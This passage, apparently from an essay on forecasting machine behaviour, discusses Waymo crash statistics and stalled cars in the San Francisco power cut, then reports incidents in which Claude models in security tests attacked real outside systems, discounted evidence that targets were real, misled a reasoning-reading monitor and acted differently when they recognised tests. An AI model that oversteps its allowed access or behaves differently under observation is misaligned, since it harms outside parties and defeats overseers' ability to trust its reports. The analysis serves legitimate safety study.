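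Some critics doubt even Waymo's record. Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, argues that we don't know yet. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* disagrees, though one of its interviewees accepts that the analysis would be more credible if it didn't come from Waymo. The group Impact NYC claims that Waymo's cars have a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's taxis and other hired cars. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, says the claim is wrong.

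People also disagree about which human drivers to use for comparison. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes the view of Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for decades, that the right comparison is a "careful and competent" driver. If reckless drivers covered a tenth of all miles and crashed ten times as often per mile as everyone else, the other drivers' crash rate would be about 47% below the average. Waymo's injury rate would still be lower than theirs, but by much less than 82%.

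These rates support a prediction of the overall crash rate over the next few million miles in the same cities. They cover only crashes, and because they pool many versions of Waymo's software, they are weaker evidence about a version that differs a lot from earlier ones.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a remote operator a request to confirm that it is safe to go. They wait in place until someone answers.

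Waymo (2026) gave its California regulator a timeline of the outage. Some traffic lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began calling cars back because some of its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and the operators fell behind. Some cars stood still at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park or recall the cars.

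Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though some of these had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* both report more than 1,500 stalled cars, but that seems to be the number of stops.

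The consequences were still serious. KQED reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency services. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

None of this would appear in the crash rates unless another vehicle hit one of the stationary cars. Waymo also kept the number of stops confidential at first. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that at a hearing on January 9, the company's representative mentioned only a "small number of instances" of cars obstructing emergency vehicles. Waymo disclosed the total number of stops three weeks later, but reserved the right to withhold such figures in future.

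Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cause was a failure of operational management, not a fault in the cars' software. This fits Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), which says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day and that the company had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller. The requests had worked well in smaller power cuts.

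A little arithmetic shows why success in small power cuts was poor evidence about a large one. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. Suppose each operator needs 30 seconds per request, so that together they can answer 140 a minute. If the cars send 130 requests a minute, the operators can keep up. If the cars send 160, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and after an hour 1,200 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue then will wait more than eight minutes. (The rates are invented, but any queue behaves like this once requests arrive faster than people can answer them.)

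On July 4, 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Sam Gebler, the president of the firefighters' union, said that when the first car in a line can't handle a situation, the cars behind it get stuck too.

### Why copies fail together

Waymo's cars run largely the same software, so their average behavior varies less from city to city than people's. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rates in its five cities are all between 0.52 and 0.86. Police in different cities may record crashes differently, which could explain part of the human variation. Still, Waymo's injury crash rate in one of these cities is a decent guide to its rate in another.

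Shared software also means that whatever stops one car is likely to stop others. Suppose 829 cars each have a 1% chance of stalling in a given hour. An average of about eight will stall per hour, whether or not their failures are related. If the failures are independent, an hour with 30 stalled cars will almost never happen. If the cars always stall together, all 829 will stall in one hour out of 100, on average, and none will stall in the other 99.

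Real fleets fall somewhere in between. If n cars each stall with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two cars' failures, then the typical variation in the number of stalled cars is

√( n p (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

If failures are independent, ρ is 0 and the number typically varies by about three cars. If ρ is only 0.05, it varies by about 19. The average is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart, just as the average success rate of the six imaginary cars couldn't be used to tell which journeys would fail. Someone who runs a city's ambulances needs to know about ρ, and they can't measure it by testing one car at a time, however many miles they test.

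Stanford CIS notes that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars first. That is hard if the operators handle each car separately.

People's errors are usually more scattered. One driver looking at a phone doesn't make 800 others do the same. Drivers also differ in how cautious they are at a dark junction, so somebody usually goes first. The disagreement among insurance underwriters described earlier is a nuisance for customers, but similar variety among drivers helps keep traffic moving. People can still fail together when they face the same problem. The police had to direct traffic that evening, and Waymo blames most of the city's gridlock on the dark lights themselves.

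Copies of an AI system are much easier to correct than people. After the power cut, Waymo sent its whole fleet an update that gives the cars more information about regional power cuts, and set up an alert for sudden rises in requests. Nobody can change the habits of every human driver in a city at once. But a mistake in such an update would also reach every car.

### Claude models outside their tests

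Researchers can count the failures of driverless cars, which do only one job. AI agents built on language models do many jobs, and most of what outsiders know about their conduct comes from incidents that companies disclose. After OpenAI disclosed the July 2026 break-in mentioned earlier, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own security test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered outside systems (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Anthropic later found a fourth, and other companies disclosed security incidents of their own.

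In September, Anthropic published a detailed assessment of its four incidents. Each test asked a model to break into a fictional organisation's computer and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model was in a simulation with no internet access, and didn't specify which systems it could attack. But Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests had misunderstood each other, and a configuration error had left the internet connection open. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the filters that normally stop Claude from helping with cyberattacks.

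The four models went wrong in different ways:

| Model | What its reasoning said about the outside systems | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | They belonged to a simulated internet | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database |
| An internal research model | They were other players' targets in a sealed copy of the internet | Broke into an outside system, then recognised a real company's name and stopped |
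| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real but part of the exercise | Attacked the same real company in four separate runs |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | They were part of the exercise | Tried repeatedly to abandon the task, but also entered an outside system |

In another example of correlated failure, all four runs of Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for their target, a fictional company with almost the same name.

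Nobody gave the same tests to human security experts on the same misconfigured network, so the incidents don't show how much better people would have done. A professional would normally have a contract that names the permitted targets and could go to prison for attacking any others.

### How the models discounted the evidence

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic's researchers later showed separate copies of the model each result it had received, one at a time, the copies judged that 79% probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly identified only about 1% as signs of the real internet. The internal research model showed a milder version of the same bias while it was trying to work out where it was. Its reasoning labelled 31% of the evidence as real, while a separate copy labelled 66% as real.

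The researchers could also return to a chosen moment in the record, change something and run the model again, as defenders of the old argument say engineers can. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, they added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model mentioned in its reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence. It dropped the plan's original route only when the researchers added a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

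Opus 4.7's behavior depended on a different fact, whether access was forbidden. More evidence that the company was real made no difference, since the model already treated it as real. A notice that access was forbidden cut the share of replays in which the model acted against the company from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. A forecaster would therefore need to know which fact mattered for each model.

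The replays also made the internal model's decision to stop less reassuring to the researchers. When they reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If a person had made the decision, investigators would have had only the original decision as evidence.

### What reading the internals added

Anthropic's researchers used two interpretability tools, including the natural language autoencoders described earlier, to check whether Mythos 5's reasoning matched its activations. They examined 234 actions for which the reasoning called the environment simulated. For 44 of them (19%), one tool's description of the activations indicated that the environment was real. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were also slightly more prominent in the activations when the model wrote that its environment was simulated.

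The researchers call this evidence weak. The autoencoders can produce false descriptions, and one such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise what the model was writing. The researchers put more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions, because they have more experience interpreting them. They read the model's internals weeks or months after the runs had ended, and the results supported a suspicion that other methods had already raised.

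Seeing a model's written reasoning can make a monitor less effective. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which reviews records after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's claims about a simulation led it to conclude that nothing was wrong. When researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can interrupt a model while it works, reliably caught this behaviour in tests.

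### Explaining the incidents and foreseeing them

Anthropic later revised its explanation of the incidents. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026), it treated them as closer to operational failures and accepted that the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September, it thought it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now also blamed biased reasoning and recklessness, though it still couldn't find a single root cause.

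The incidents were harder to foresee. Anthropic had reported milder forms of both tendencies in earlier models, but its tests before release did not reveal how severe they could be. It had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Once the researchers knew what to look for, they built one and found that the harmful behavior was easy to bring out. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

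Anthropic also now considers it a mistake to have left some tasks out of Mythos 5's training. These tasks rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic trained one version with them and one without, and chose the one without, partly because employees found it more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs.

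### Limits that somebody has to set up

The incidents also expose a weakness in the premise that engineers can limit a machine's permissions. The sentence about having no internet access did not enforce that limit. Ordinary software had to enforce it, and somebody had set up that software wrongly. A formal proof might not have helped, because a network that correctly applies its settings will still connect a model to the internet if the settings allow it.

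After the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, it tried to end the task with a command meant for that purpose, but a second configuration error stopped the command from working. It tried seven more times during the run. A forecaster who relied on the design by Anthropic's engineers would have expected the command to work.

According to Anthropic, good isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But isolation can't address every concern about a model that needs the internet to do its job. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case where the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

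### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Tests predict less if a model behaves differently when it recognises them. Suppose a model takes a share r of test cases for tests. It misbehaves at rate a in those cases, and at rate b when it thinks the situation is real. The testers will measure

r × a + (1 − r) × b

If a model recognises 90% of the tests as tests, never misbehaves in those, and misbehaves in 8% of the rest, the measured rate is 0.8%. In real use, if it never mistakes a situation for a test, the rate will be 8%, ten times as high. Running more tests of the same kind will make the 0.8% estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to 8%.

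Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed this pattern in 2025. In the experiment described earlier, suppressing its recognition of tests raised its misbehaviour from 0% to about 8%. Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. When researchers asked whether its actions might do real harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when they described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't see.

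Tests can also overstate the danger. In Anthropic's new security exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only in runs where they had said, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. If a model misbehaves in 30% of the cases it takes for simulations and 1% of those it takes for real, testers who convince it that a simulation is real a tenth of the time will measure about 27%. That is far above the rate in ordinary use, provided the model can tell real use from a simulation. In the incidents, Mythos 5 couldn't, or at least its reasoning reached the wrong conclusion. Anthropic suggests that, because many of its training tasks take place in simulations, its models may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

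More realistic tests should help, but they are hard to build. Anthropic's tests use another AI system to play the people the model interacts with, and that system's messages can read as though a language model wrote them, which can reveal to the model that it is being tested.

People behave differently under observation too. Most learners drive more carefully with an examiner in the car, so insurers also look at a driver's record over the following years. Companies can also study a model's conduct after release, but they replace their models every few months, and each new one starts without a record.
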